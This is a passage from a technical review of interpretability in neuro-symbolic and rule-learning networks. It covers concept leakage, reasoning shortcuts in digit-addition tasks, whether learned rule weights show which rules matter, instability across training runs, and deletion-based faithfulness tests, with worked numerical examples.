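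Rounding the truth degrees to 0 or 1 stops the leak in this example, but the network then classifies every tomato as an apple and is right only half the time. Rounding also doesn't ensure that a concept depends on the right part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga cites research from 2021 that found a network can predict a concept accurately while relying partly on features unrelated to it.

### The defence of leakage

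Espinosa Zarlenga argues that useful models often need leakage, although most researchers in the field want to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal features lacks "scales", for example, a model that uses only those features cannot reliably recognise reptiles.

He tested this on photographs of 200 bird species, using only 22 of the dataset's 112 concepts. A strict model that used only these concepts identified 47.61 per cent of the birds correctly. A leaky model, which also used 500 unnamed numbers computed from the photograph, identified 73.31 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, scoring 93.90 and 93.65 out of 100 on a standard measure.

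A common objection to leakage is that it makes a model respond unpredictably when people correct its concepts. In the tomato example, changing "red" from 0.6 to its true value of 1 raises the product to 0.8 and makes the right answer wrong, because the correction overwrites the leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some leaky models stopped benefiting from corrections when concepts were missing. He fixed this by adding a training term that penalises wrong answers given after all the concepts are set to their true values, which shows that leaky models can still benefit from corrections.

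He calls leakage benign if the unnamed information makes up for what the concepts leave out, and if the information about each concept stays in a part that people can correct without disturbing the rest. The leak in the tomato example is not benign in this sense, because redness and the leaked information share a single number.

Another objection is that leakage makes models uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this claim without first defining interpretability. He then compares the models on a measure others have used, the weights they use to combine concepts into an answer. For each species, he lists the five inputs with the largest weights. On average, the leaky model shared 4.31 of these with the strict model, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the extra training term, the overlap was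 only 2.01.

This comparison shows that the two models rank the concepts similarly, but it doesn't show how much of the leaky model's answer comes from the concepts. The 500 unnamed numbers could together outweigh five large inputs even if each number has a small weight. The unnamed numbers must also supply information that the concepts lack, because the leaky model did better after several corrections than the strict model did with all 22 concepts correct.

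Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts then explain the answer only in part, but considers a partial explanation useful. He adds that when concepts are missing, strict models cannot fully explain their predictions either. That seems wrong if the aim is to explain what the model did, because a strict model's concepts account for all its answers, including the wrong ones. They may not, however, account for the bird's true species.

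He considers the safety objections legitimate, namely that leakage may help a model exploit accidental patterns in its training data and may make corrections fail when conditions change. But he says the problem of accidental patterns affects neural networks in general.

For rule networks, the defence works best when the unnamed information travels by a separate path that readers can see, as the corrections in RUNES do. If the information is hidden inside the truth degree of "red", readers have no warning that it is there.

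### Right answers with wrong meanings

In the tomato example, "red" still means red after rounding. If training provides no labels for the concepts, a concept can have the wrong meaning even after rounding, as with the network that reads every digit as 0. This is called a reasoning shortcut, in which a network gives the right answers but has learned the wrong meanings for its concepts.

Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and adds them. The rule of addition is fixed, and the only training label is the correct sum. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, a 2 with a 3 and a 2 with a 4, so the sums are 5 and 6. Six ways of reading the digits give both sums correctly.

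| 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Sums in training | Answer for a 3 and a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 and 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 and 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 and 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 and 6 | 1 |

Only the third row is correct, but it fits the training data no better than the others. If a network has learned the fifth row, its explanation of the answer for a 2 and a 3 is 4 + 1 = 5. The sum is right, but it has both digits wrong. The mistake shows up only on a new pair, such as a 3 and a 4.

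Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse the causes of such shortcuts and test several remedies on four datasets. Shortcuts are not failures of training, since they achieve the best possible score on the training data. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) expresses the condition in one equation:

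β(α(c)) = β(c)

Here c is the list of true concepts, α changes their meanings and β applies the rule. In the fifth row, α turns 2 and 3 into 4 and 1, and β gives 5 for both pairs. The same paper cites a result by Marconato and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, every optimal solution is one of these fixed readings or a mixture of them.

Ideally, the network would be uncertain among the six readings, but many systems can't be, because they predict each concept independently. Suppose such a network reads a 2 as "2" or "3" with equal probability, and does the same for a 3. Given one of each, it gets the sum of 5 only half the time, because the rest of the time it reads both digits as 2 or both as 3. Training therefore pushes it to commit to a single reading, and it can become confident in a wrong one. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic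 Learning* (2026) describes two recent remedies. One combines several concept predictors trained to differ from each other, and the other uses a model that can represent dependencies between concepts. People can't use the resulting uncertainty to find the right reading, but they can use it to see when not to trust the names.

Other remedies try to rule out the wrong readings. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) examines two of them and their limits. The first requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts. In the digit example, this would exclude only the fourth row, which reads both 2 and 4 as "3", so the network can't tell which to draw. In the other wrong rows, each digit still has its own symbol, so the network can learn to draw a 2 whenever the symbol is "4". The second remedy labels some concepts. One labelled 2 would be enough here, because once the network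 reads 2 correctly, the sums determine the other digits. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit for this purpose.

More varied training data can also help. Adding pairs of a 3 and a 4, with the sum 7, would exclude all five wrong rows. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) automate this kind of repair in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Their program checks whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended meanings and, if not, adds constraints until it does. They prove that the check is always correct and that the repair needs at most one step for each wrong reading.

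However, the check can be very slow. Takemura and colleagues assume that each symbol has a different meaning, which still allows 3,628,800 readings of ten digits. A quick test is to swap the meanings of two symbols and see whether the constraints still hold. They show that a system free of shortcuts must pass this test, but that passing does not rule shortcuts out, because three or more symbols can also exchange meanings at once. Deciding whether a system is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of shortcuts.

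Shortcuts matter most when people reuse the concepts for another task. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights but still makes the right decisions, because both are reasons to stop. Marra and colleagues point out that if the same concepts are then used to control an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian, the vehicle could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

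A network can also satisfy a rule by never predicting that the rule's condition is true. For example, a network that never detects pedestrians never breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop". *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* treats this as a separate kind of shortcut.

### Learning the rules and concepts together

A fixed rule such as addition limits what the concepts can mean, but a network that also learns the rules can compensate for any exchange of meanings by changing the rules. Suppose one unit responds to images of 3 and another to images of 5. The network can learn that the sum is 8 when both units are active, whatever people call them. Any of the 3,628,800 ways to name ten such units fits the answers equally well, as long as the names in the rules change to match.

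A unit can also learn the whole task by itself. If unit 1 detects apples, the network needs only the rule "apple if unit 1". This rule can be sound and complete even though all the computation that recognizes apples happens inside the unit.

A network's structure can prevent a single unit from computing the whole answer. In Bizzaro and Daniele's noughts and crosses task, the image network processes each square separately, so no unit can detect a win by itself. After they named the units, the OR-of-ANDs version of their model gave the exact formula for a win, with all eight winning lines, in 4 of 30 runs.

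Bizzaro and Daniele also showed how a good rule can lead a network to learn the intended concepts. In an artificial task about wildfires, an image network had to detect forests and dry vegetation, but training provided only the overall fire risk. The rules were fixed and correct. Under one of them, a fire has fuel if there is a forest, or if there is dry vegetation and wind. The network learned both concepts with high accuracy. Swapping them would produce wrong answers on calm days, because dry vegetation counts only when there is wind. In the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", by contrast, the two conditions can be swapped without changing the answer.

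Another option is to learn concepts without naming them in advance. The system in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* groups similar stretches of a signal into numbered patterns and learns rules about which pattern occurs in which region. This avoids misleading names, but people have to work out what each pattern means by looking at it, for instance to see whether it rises or falls. The paper says this approach avoids "label leakage", its term for depending on labels for the parts of an input, which is different from the leakage discussed above.

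### Breaking the relation

Rules can also refer to relations such as "same" and "different". Researchers can test whether a network uses a relation by breaking that relation and seeing whether performance falls. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, ran this test on a network that separates an image into objects, describes each object with a string of 0s and 1s, and compares the strings using small look-up tables.

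In one puzzle, the network is given two shapes that are either the same or different and must choose another pair with the same relation. It was trained on only 5 of the 100 shapes but was right 88.49 per cent of the time on new ones. When Eren and colleagues reversed the task, so that the correct pair had the opposite relation, it scored 87.78 per cent. In another puzzle, the network must find the shape missing from a set of three. It scored 84.43 per cent, but only 23.81 per cent when they picked the "correct" answers at random. They conclude that the network captures the relations and does not exploit shortcuts.

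These two controls may not distinguish a network that uses the relation from one that uses an accidental clue. If a puzzle has two candidates, reversing the task only swaps the right and wrong answers, so a network that relied on an accidental clue could do equally well on both versions. Random answers are unrelated to both the shapes and any accidental clue, so the network would fail whether it had used the relation or the clue.

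A better control would break the relation and leave everything else unchanged, for example by hiding the puzzle and showing only the candidate answers. Eren and colleagues mention an earlier study that did this with a well-known set of visual puzzles. A network that saw only the candidates came close to the best accuracy of the time, so the correct answer could often be identified without the puzzle.

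Eren and colleagues also ran a more informative control on puzzles in which a property such as size changes along a row, a column or one of two diagonals. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to identify the direction of change from the outputs of different layers. They then replaced the learned look-up tables with random ones and, in the second layer, also made the wiring random.

| Input to the probe | Familiar shapes | New shapes |
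|---|---|---|
| Objects before any comparison | 67.5% | 64.7% |
| First layer, random tables | 75.9% | 70.4% |
| First layer, learned tables | 80.7% | 72.4% |
| Second layer, random tables and wiring | 71.4% | 65.8% |
| Second layer, learned tables and wiring | 86.4% | 80.3% |

The first layer made the direction easier to identify, but it achieved about two thirds of the improvement on familiar shapes, and three quarters on new ones, with random tables in place of learned ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from the wiring, which the designers had fixed so that each table compares the same feature of two objects. Without the test using random tables, that benefit could easily have been credited to the learned operations. In the second layer, learning made a difference of about 15 points.

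## Does a large weight mark a rule that matters?

A rule can matter because the network depends on it, or because it describes a real pattern in the domain, such as how relatives are connected. People who read a list of weighted rules usually assume that the first ones matter most, but a rule near the top of Neural LP's list can be nonsense, even though the confidences are the exact coefficients that the network uses.

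### Rules that share a condition

On data about family relationships, Neural LP's top rule for "son" was sensible: C is A's son if C is the brother of one of A's sons. But its next rule was that C is A's son if C is A's brother, which is wrong. Sadeghian and colleagues show that such mistakes follow from how Neural LP computes confidences.

Suppose the network starts at A and takes two steps. At the first step, it gives weight 0.6 to moving to a son of A and 0.4 to staying at A. At the second, it gives 0.7 to moving to a brother and 0.3 to moving from a mother to her child. The four combinations of a first and second step are rules for "C is A's son", and each rule's confidence is the product of its two weights.

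| First step | Then to a brother (0.7) | Then from a mother to her child (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| To a son of A (0.6) | C is the brother of A's son: 0.42 | A's son is C's mother: 0.18 |
| Stay at A (0.4) | C is A's brother: 0.28 | A is C's mother: 0.12 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the top three rules are in the same order as in Neural LP's published list. The rule with weight 0.28 is always false, and the rule with weight 0.18 can never apply, because a son can't be a mother. The rule with weight 0.12 comes last, even though it is right about half the time, since a mother's child may be a son or a daughter.

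Each number in the top row is 1.5 times the number below it. The rows of a table of products are always multiples of each other, a property called rank one. The network therefore cannot lower the confidence of the false brother rule without also weakening one of the other rules.

For the same reason, the top two rules must share a condition, apart from ties. The top rule combines the options with the largest weight at each step. If another rule differs from it in both conditions, replacing one of them with the top rule's condition cannot lower the confidence. This gives a third rule that ranks at least as high, so the rule in second place, unless tied, differs from the top rule in only one condition. Sadeghian and colleagues extend this to longer rules. If a domain has two correct rules with three conditions each and none in common, the network must also give at least two other rules at least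 as much confidence as the weaker correct rule.

The proof covers a simplified model in which short rules include a step that stays at the same entity, as in the table. Neural LP instead handles short rules with additional weights, so the paper claims the result only for Neural LP's longest rules. However, the table also holds for Neural LP if it takes its final answer entirely from the second step. DRUM avoids the restriction by adding up several such tables.

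Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a direct indicator of a rule's importance. That is right about families, but the weight does describe the network's computation, which adds 0.28 to the score of A's brother as a candidate son. The false rule may do little harm to the predictions. If A has two sons, each scores at least 0.42 through the other, so both rank above A's brother. With rules of up to two relations, Neural LP ranked the correct answer first in 86 per cent of the family questions and in the top ten in 99 per cent. The figures for DRUM with four sub-models were 89 and 100 per cent.

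The systems' rule lists differed more than their scores did. Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to read each system's rules in order of confidence and identify the first one that seemed wrong. The students did not know which system had produced which list. The table shows how many correct rules came before the first error.

| Relation | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
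| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

This test is small, with three relations and two students as judges, and it ignores every rule after the first incorrect one. Neural LP's list for "wife" would have scored 0 because its top rule was that C is A's wife if A is the husband of C's husband. The correct rule, that B is A's wife if A is B's husband, came second. The students judged whether the rules are true of families, so their judgments don't show which list describes its network better.

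### Random rules with fitted weights

If false rules can support good predictions, perhaps random rules can too. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, published in November 2026 by Javier Fumanal-Idocin and Javier Andreu-Perez, tests this on 42 tabular datasets of 500 to 67,557 rows each. The rule weights in these experiments are mostly signed.

The study examines four published learners. RRL adds up the signed weights of its rules. RL-Net learns an ordered list of rules, and the first one that holds decides the answer. DR-Net learns a set of rules for each class. GradTree learns a decision tree, in which every path from the root to a leaf is a rule.

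Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez first ran each learner as published. They then kept its rules but replaced its way of combining them with logistic regression, which learns a new signed weight for each rule (the number of points the rule adds). Finally, they replaced the learned rules with random rules of the same size and fitted the weights in the same way. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, out of 100.

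| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules, new weights | Own rules minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 66.26 | 5.08 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 52.49 | 14.15 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 51.82 | 9.70 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 51.16 | 8.34 |

Refitting the weights improved the average score of every learner, although the gain for DR-Net was not statistically significant. RRL is the most informative case because it already added up signed weights before refitting. It gained 4.35 points, which suggests that its original weights were not the best for its rules. Part of the gain may instead come from the extra emphasis the regression gives to rare classes, which macro-F1 rewards. For RL-Net, refitting also changed the method of prediction from letting one rule decide to adding up all the rules that hold. GradTree gained least, probably because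 only one leaf of a tree applies to each input, so there is nothing to add up.

A separate test used 30 random decision trees, again with fitted weights. The trees scored 72.24, higher than all four learners, even after the learners' own weights were refitted. The comparison is uneven because the trees have up to 960 leaves in total, each of which is a rule, and 30 rules apply to any given input, one from each tree. Random rules of the same size did not beat any learner's published score. The closest was RRL, which scored 67.00 against 66.26 for the random rules.

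Random rules can do well even without a large set. FLARE, the system that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose, describes each numerical variable with labels such as "low" and "fairly high". Its rules are mostly single conditions with signed weights. With 100 random one-condition rules and learned points, a single FLARE model scored 71.26. RRL, the best of the published rule learners, scored 69.99 even after the researchers tuned its settings. Letting FLARE search for its conditions raised its score to 73.62. The full system, which averages eight larger models, reached 77.67, about the same as a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

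The benefit of searching depends on how many conditions there are to choose from. On photographs of 200 bird species described by 112 concepts, FLARE scored 39.07 with search and 39.46 without it. On Cora, a collection of linked documents described by thousands of words, search raised accuracy from 45.0 to 70.6 per cent with one way of describing each document's neighbours, and from 51.7 to 72.6 per cent with another. Most words are absent from most documents, so a random combination of words almost never occurs and its weight almost never affects a prediction.

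Signed weights can also make up for missing rules. Suppose an object is an apple exactly when it is red and round, and a network has only the two rules "red" and "round". The network starts every object at −1.5, adds 1 for each rule the object satisfies, and predicts "apple" if the total is positive. A red, round object scores 0.5, an object with only one of these properties scores −0.5, and an object with neither scores −1.5. The network is therefore always right, although neither rule alone defines an apple.

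Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez observed this kind of compensation on four artificial tasks, where each class was a known combination of conditions on ten concepts. Every version of FLARE reached a perfect macro-F1 of 100, with or without search, but the share of true combinations that a rule matched exactly was very different.

| Version of FLARE | Macro-F1 | True combinations found with search | Without search |
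|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, with rules of one or two conditions | 100 | 90% | 42% |
| One model, with one-condition rules | 100 | 46% | 8% |

Even perfect accuracy does not show that a network has found the rules of the domain, and a large weight on a rule may only reflect its usefulness in combination with the others. Still, learned rules are not arbitrary. All four published learners found rules that were much better than random ones of the same size, and RL-Net's were better on 41 of the 42 datasets. In the artificial tasks, search also found far more of the true combinations, though this difference was not visible in the accuracy figures.

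### Rules that trade weight

Weights are even harder to interpret when two rules always hold together. Suppose a network has three rules for apples, and in all the available photographs, a round object has a stem if and only if it has a leaf. Three training runs could produce the following weights.

| Rule for "apple" | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
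| Round and has a stem | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Round and has a leaf | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 |

The stem rule and the leaf rule have a combined weight of 0.6 in every run, so the three networks give identical outputs for all these photographs. But a different rule has the largest weight in each run. In the first run it is "red and round", even though the other two rules together contribute more whenever they both hold, and someone who looked for a single important rule would miss that combined contribution.

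This is a stronger example than the alternative attention weights found for single texts, because here the networks' outputs agree on every available photograph. Testing on those photographs therefore cannot show which weights are right, but a new photograph could distinguish the networks. For a round, green object with a stem and no leaf, the networks would output 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, and only the second would classify it as an apple at a threshold of 0.5.

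Training can turn a small accidental difference between such rules into a large one. In the first run, an apple that is not red gets an output of 0.6 if it has a stem and a leaf. The slope formula for soft selection, wᵢ(tᵢ − y), gives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 for the stem rule's score and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 for the leaf rule's. Plain gradient descent will raise the stem rule's score faster because its weight was already larger. If the leaf rule had started with the larger weight, its score would have risen faster instead.

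Points can be moved between signed weights in the same way, and even between a weight and the starting score. One of FLARE's published rule lists predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with positive points counting towards the lower income. Everyone starts at −1.13, and the rule "sex is Female" adds 0.33. Since the records contain only two sexes, starting everyone at −0.80 and subtracting 0.33 for men would leave each person's score unchanged. Yet readers would see a rule linking women to low incomes in the first list and one linking men to high incomes in the second.

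Some rules in the list also overlap. An unmarried woman gets 2.36 points from "relationship is Unmarried and sex is Female", 0.49 from "relationship is Unmarried" and 0.33 from "sex is Female". Being recorded as female can therefore add up to 2.69 points for someone who is unmarried, although the rule "sex is Female" adds only 0.33 by itself. To find the effect of a property, a reader has to add up the points from every rule that mentions it.

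### Different runs, different rules

Evidence on how often such differences arise in practice is patchy, because studies of rule networks report variation in scores more often than variation in rules. Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained their event predictor from four random starting points. On a dataset of holidays, the average error was 0.147 after the initial rule learning, with a standard deviation of 0.082. After they refined the rules and trained further, it was 0.054, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The four runs ended with nearly equal errors, but their rules could still have differed.

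In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) tested ∂ILP, a system that uses softmax to spread weight over candidate rules. They trained it 200 times, from different starting points, on each of 20 small tasks. On 11 tasks, every run found rules that worked on new data, but only 10 per cent of runs did so on "Fizz", the task of recognising multiples of three. Evans and Grefenstette do not consider the failures a problem, since a user can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training error.

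Successful runs can still find different rules. In one task, ∂ILP had to tell from images of two digits whether the left one was smaller. One solution defined "less than" in the usual way, by linking each number to the next. Another generated the numbers above the left digit and checked whether the right digit was among them. Both give correct answers, but Evans and Grefenstette describe solutions like the second as less readable.

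They also mislabelled some training examples to see how this affected the spread of the rule weights. If every example of "even" is mislabelled, ∂ILP learns a rule for odd numbers and puts all the weight on it. A weight close to 1 can thus show that the examples consistently support a rule, even when their labels are wrong.

Spare rules make the weights harder to read but can make training much more reliable. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (2022) tests a related system on recognising multiples of six. The system invents intermediate relations to use in its rules, and the task needs at least three. When the system had exactly three, about 0.02 per cent of runs found a solution that was at least approximately correct, compared with 65 per cent when it had 50. Removing all the spare parts to get a unique set of rules might therefore make training fail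 almost every time.

Research on rule learners without neural networks has directly measured how stable the rules are. *MOSS* (Liu and Mazumder, 2025) compared methods that each choose nine rules to predict a number from a table of galaxy data. It split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and counted the rules that a method chose in all five.

| Method | Rules chosen all five times, out of nine | Variation explained in the test data (R²) |
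|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, which aims for accuracy | 0 | 0.85 |
| SIRUS, which favours recurring rules | 2 | 0.74 |
| MOSS, which balances the two | 4 | 0.83 |

The most accurate method learned no rule that appeared in all five splits of the data, while MOSS learned four and was only slightly less accurate. This shows that aiming for stability can improve it, but because the runs used different data, it doesn't show how much the rules vary with the random starting point alone.

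Many models may fit the same data about equally well, which makes it unclear which one people should interpret. The statistician Leo Breiman called this problem the Rashomon effect. The models may also disagree about individual cases. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) reports a rule list that was 1 per cent less accurate than the best one but gave different answers for 11 per cent of the training data. On records of criminal defendants, two rule lists predicted reoffending with accuracies of 62.5 and 60.9 per cent but scored quite differently on measures of discrimination.

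Networks with similar rule lists can also behave differently. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) trained eight neural networks from different starting points to balance a pole on a moving cart, then extracted rules from records of what each network did. On average, a pair of networks shared 56 per cent of the distinct rules in their two lists combined. In new situations, they chose the same action only 51.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected if both chose left or right at random. The rules divided each measurement into only four levels, so they could easily miss differences that mattered. Weights inside a rule network do not have this particular defect, but the result is still a reason not to treat overlap between lists as agreement between models.

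One response is to look at many good models instead of one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks input variables by their importance across 10,000 decision trees and compares this ranking with the one from the single best tree. On seven of its datasets, Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from −0.22 to 0.71. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best, the range was 0.59 to 0.93, so 100 trees gave a much more stable ranking than one. Rules could be ranked in the same way across repeated training runs. However, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that there may be many equally good combinations of models. Averaging over many networks can help identify patterns that the data support, but the average doesn't describe the particular network whose prediction someone wants explained.

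## What intervention tests and studies with people show

In *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez fitted new weights whenever they replaced a learner's rules, so they were comparing different models. To find out what a single trained network depends on, a researcher has to freeze it, alter one rule and measure how the output changes. The researcher can delete the rule, keep only that rule, replace it with a random one, or change the input so that one of the rule's conditions fails.

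### Necessity and sufficiency

Deleting a rule tests whether it is necessary for the output, and keeping only that rule tests whether it is sufficient. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss a pair of scores that DeYoung and colleagues devised for highlighted words in a text. The same scores work for rules. If y is the network's output, y₋ᵢ the output without rule i, and yᵢ the output with rule i alone, then

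necessity = y − y₋ᵢ

sufficiency gap = y − yᵢ

A necessary rule has a large necessity score, and a sufficient rule has a small sufficiency gap.

In soft selection, deleting a rule also removes its weight, so the tester must decide whether to rescale the other weights. If they stay fixed, the rule's necessity is wᵢtᵢ, which is its contribution. If they are rescaled to sum to 1, its necessity is wᵢ(tᵢ − y) / (1 − wᵢ), which is the slope for the rule's score, divided by the remaining weight. The table applies both conventions to the green apple with a stem, for which the full network's output is 0.4.

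| Rule (weight, truth degree) | Deleted, others fixed | Deleted, others rescaled | Alone, weight fixed | Alone, weight rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round (0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green and round (0.3, 1) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Round and has a stem (0.1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The full network outputs 0.4, so at a threshold of 0.5 its answer is "not an apple". Deleting the red rule while keeping the other weights fixed leaves the output at 0.4, so the rule looks irrelevant. If the other weights are rescaled, the output rises to 1.0 and the answer changes, which makes the rule look decisive. Its necessity score is then −0.6, because the rule lowered the output. To explain a "no", the tester should therefore score 1 − y instead of y, which gives the red rule a necessity of +0.6.

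Keeping the other weights fixed in effect replaces the rule with one that never holds, while rescaling them replaces it with one whose truth degree equals the weighted average of the others. A tester could also swap in random rules. If these held for the photograph half the time, the output would average 0.7.

Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also give different answers. In max-Neural-LP, where only the best match counts, two matching rules with the same confidence are each sufficient, but neither is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other in place. Deleting rules one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. Only deleting both shows that the prediction depends on the pair.

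*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) runs both kinds of test on features inside a language model. For sufficiency, it measures the probability of the model's answer when the model runs normally, when the internal state is set to zero, and when only the chosen features are put back. For the apple, with the weights fixed, the corresponding outputs are 0.4 with all the rules, 0 with none and 0.3 with the green rule alone, so the green rule recovers three quarters of the output.

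### Changing a condition

A rule also implies how the output should change when one of its conditions changes. If "green" falls to 0 and nothing else changes, the apple's output should fall from 0.4 to 0.1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test in which Pornprasit and colleagues alter an input so that it no longer meets a rule's conditions, then count how often the predicted class changes or measure how far its probability moves. Counting class changes would miss the effect on the apple, because the prediction is "not an apple" both before and after.

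Changing the photograph is a harder test than changing a number inside the network. If the tester overwrites the number for "green" and the rule weights stay the same, the output must fall to 0.1, because the network calculates its output from that number. Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that the weights explain the predictions. If the tester instead recolours the apple red in the photograph, the red rule should hold and the green rule should fail, so the output should be 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 under the listed weights. This prediction will be wrong if the network misjudges the colour, or if a selector changes the weights in response to the new photograph.

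*From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) works with two rule-based predictors, LiFTER and TLogic, and records of which entities interacted and when. It uses the rules behind a prediction to choose which events to edit, then runs the frozen predictor on the edited record to confirm the new answer. This shows how the predictor responds to the edit, but not whether the same change would have the same effect in the world.

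### Training for the test

A network trained with all its rules may never have run without one of them, so its output after a deletion may reflect the unfamiliar situation more than the rule's normal role. For this reason, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, defines faithfulness using only tests that training has prepared the model for. Guide Labs trains its model on texts with hidden words, so hiding a word is a fair test. Changes to a concept must stay within the range that occurred in training.

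By the same standard, a rule network would need to be trained with some rules missing before anyone tested it by deleting rules. Its designers could drop rules at random during training, but that might make the network rely less on any single rule. The test results would then describe a network trained this way rather than one trained as usual.

Guide Labs also wants a model to show how much of each prediction its named parts account for. For rule networks, that share can matter more than the exact size of a deletion effect. On one of the datasets that Bauerschmidt and colleagues used, no rule applied to 43 per cent of the test predictions, so there was no active rule to delete for them.

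### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published criteria for faithfulness. Two check whether an explanation's numbers match the changes in the model's score, three check whether the score moves when the important features change, and three check whether the important features can support the prediction without the rest. They prove that criteria from these groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

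Shanklin and colleagues argue that this is not mainly a matter of measurement error. A list of highlighted words doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on those words or whether they are enough to produce it, and each claim needs its own test. The purpose of the explanation should also guide the evaluator's choice of what to compare the input with and how to combine the results.

For example, US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Under official guidance, a lender can identify these reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or all applicants. The two comparisons could produce different reasons for the same person.

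Their framework covers only changes to the input, but deleting a rule involves similar choices. Keeping the other weights fixed is the right choice for dividing the apple's score of 0.4 among the rules, because the contributions then add up to 0.4. Rescaling them shows what the network would do if its softmax no longer included the red rule. A report that gives only one of these results should state which convention it used.

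### Predicting behaviour without finding its cause

An interpretation can fail a deletion test and still help people predict a model's behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: a string is correct if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or if its brackets are properly nested. Only new strings such as ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but is not properly nested, could reveal which rule a model had learned.

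Some models had attention heads that distinguished brackets that broke the nesting from those that did not. Li and colleagues found these heads using only familiar strings, and the models that had them usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. To test whether the heads caused this behaviour, they forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of head then followed the rule less well, as expected. Models with another type followed it better, so those heads had been hindering the behaviour, even though their presence predicted it just as well.

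The same change had large effects on new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6 per cent on average. Li and colleagues suggest that models may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar data. They conclude that finding no effect from a deletion is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. A rule that looks unnecessary on test photographs could likewise matter for a different kind of photograph.

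### Tests on rule weights

Few researchers have published tests that delete or swap the rule weights of a trained soft-selection network. The edits to CMR and NUDGE changed the rules themselves, and the tests in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* correct concepts instead of weights.

*RulE* (2022) tests a system that predicts missing facts in a knowledge base using learned rule confidences. The system performed worse when the confidences were replaced with 1 for every rule that applied and 0 for every other rule. The confidences therefore helped as a group, but this doesn't show that the rules with the highest confidences mattered most. Performance also fell sharply when a plain sum or maximum replaced the small neural network that combines the rules, so the confidences alone don't account for the system's answers.

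When several rules favour the same option, a rule's weight may mainly reflect how the model divided weight among them. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) explains people's choices with a mixture of 12 named decision rules, such as avoiding regret. On average, about 5.8 rules were active and favoured the option most people chose. The paper therefore warns that a rule's share reflects competition among substitutes and does not reveal which rule a person used. It adds that always-active rules may gain weight by absorbing leftover prediction errors.

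A small deletion test on a related system shows substitution at work. Lee, Wang and colleagues, in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022), present SELOR, which writes one rule for each input instead of mixing many. For a positive review, the rule might be that "awesome" appears at least twice and "tasty" at least once. SELOR then predicts from the rule alone, using an estimate of how often training examples that satisfy it have each label. For a rule with n matching examples, of which a share p has the label, the estimate is

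(pn + β) / (n + Kβ)

where K is the number of labels and β is a learned constant. With two labels and β = 1, a rule that is right for 9 out of 10 examples gets 0.83 instead of 0.9, which allows for the small sample. A second neural network approximates the counts so that SELOR doesn't have to check every possible rule.

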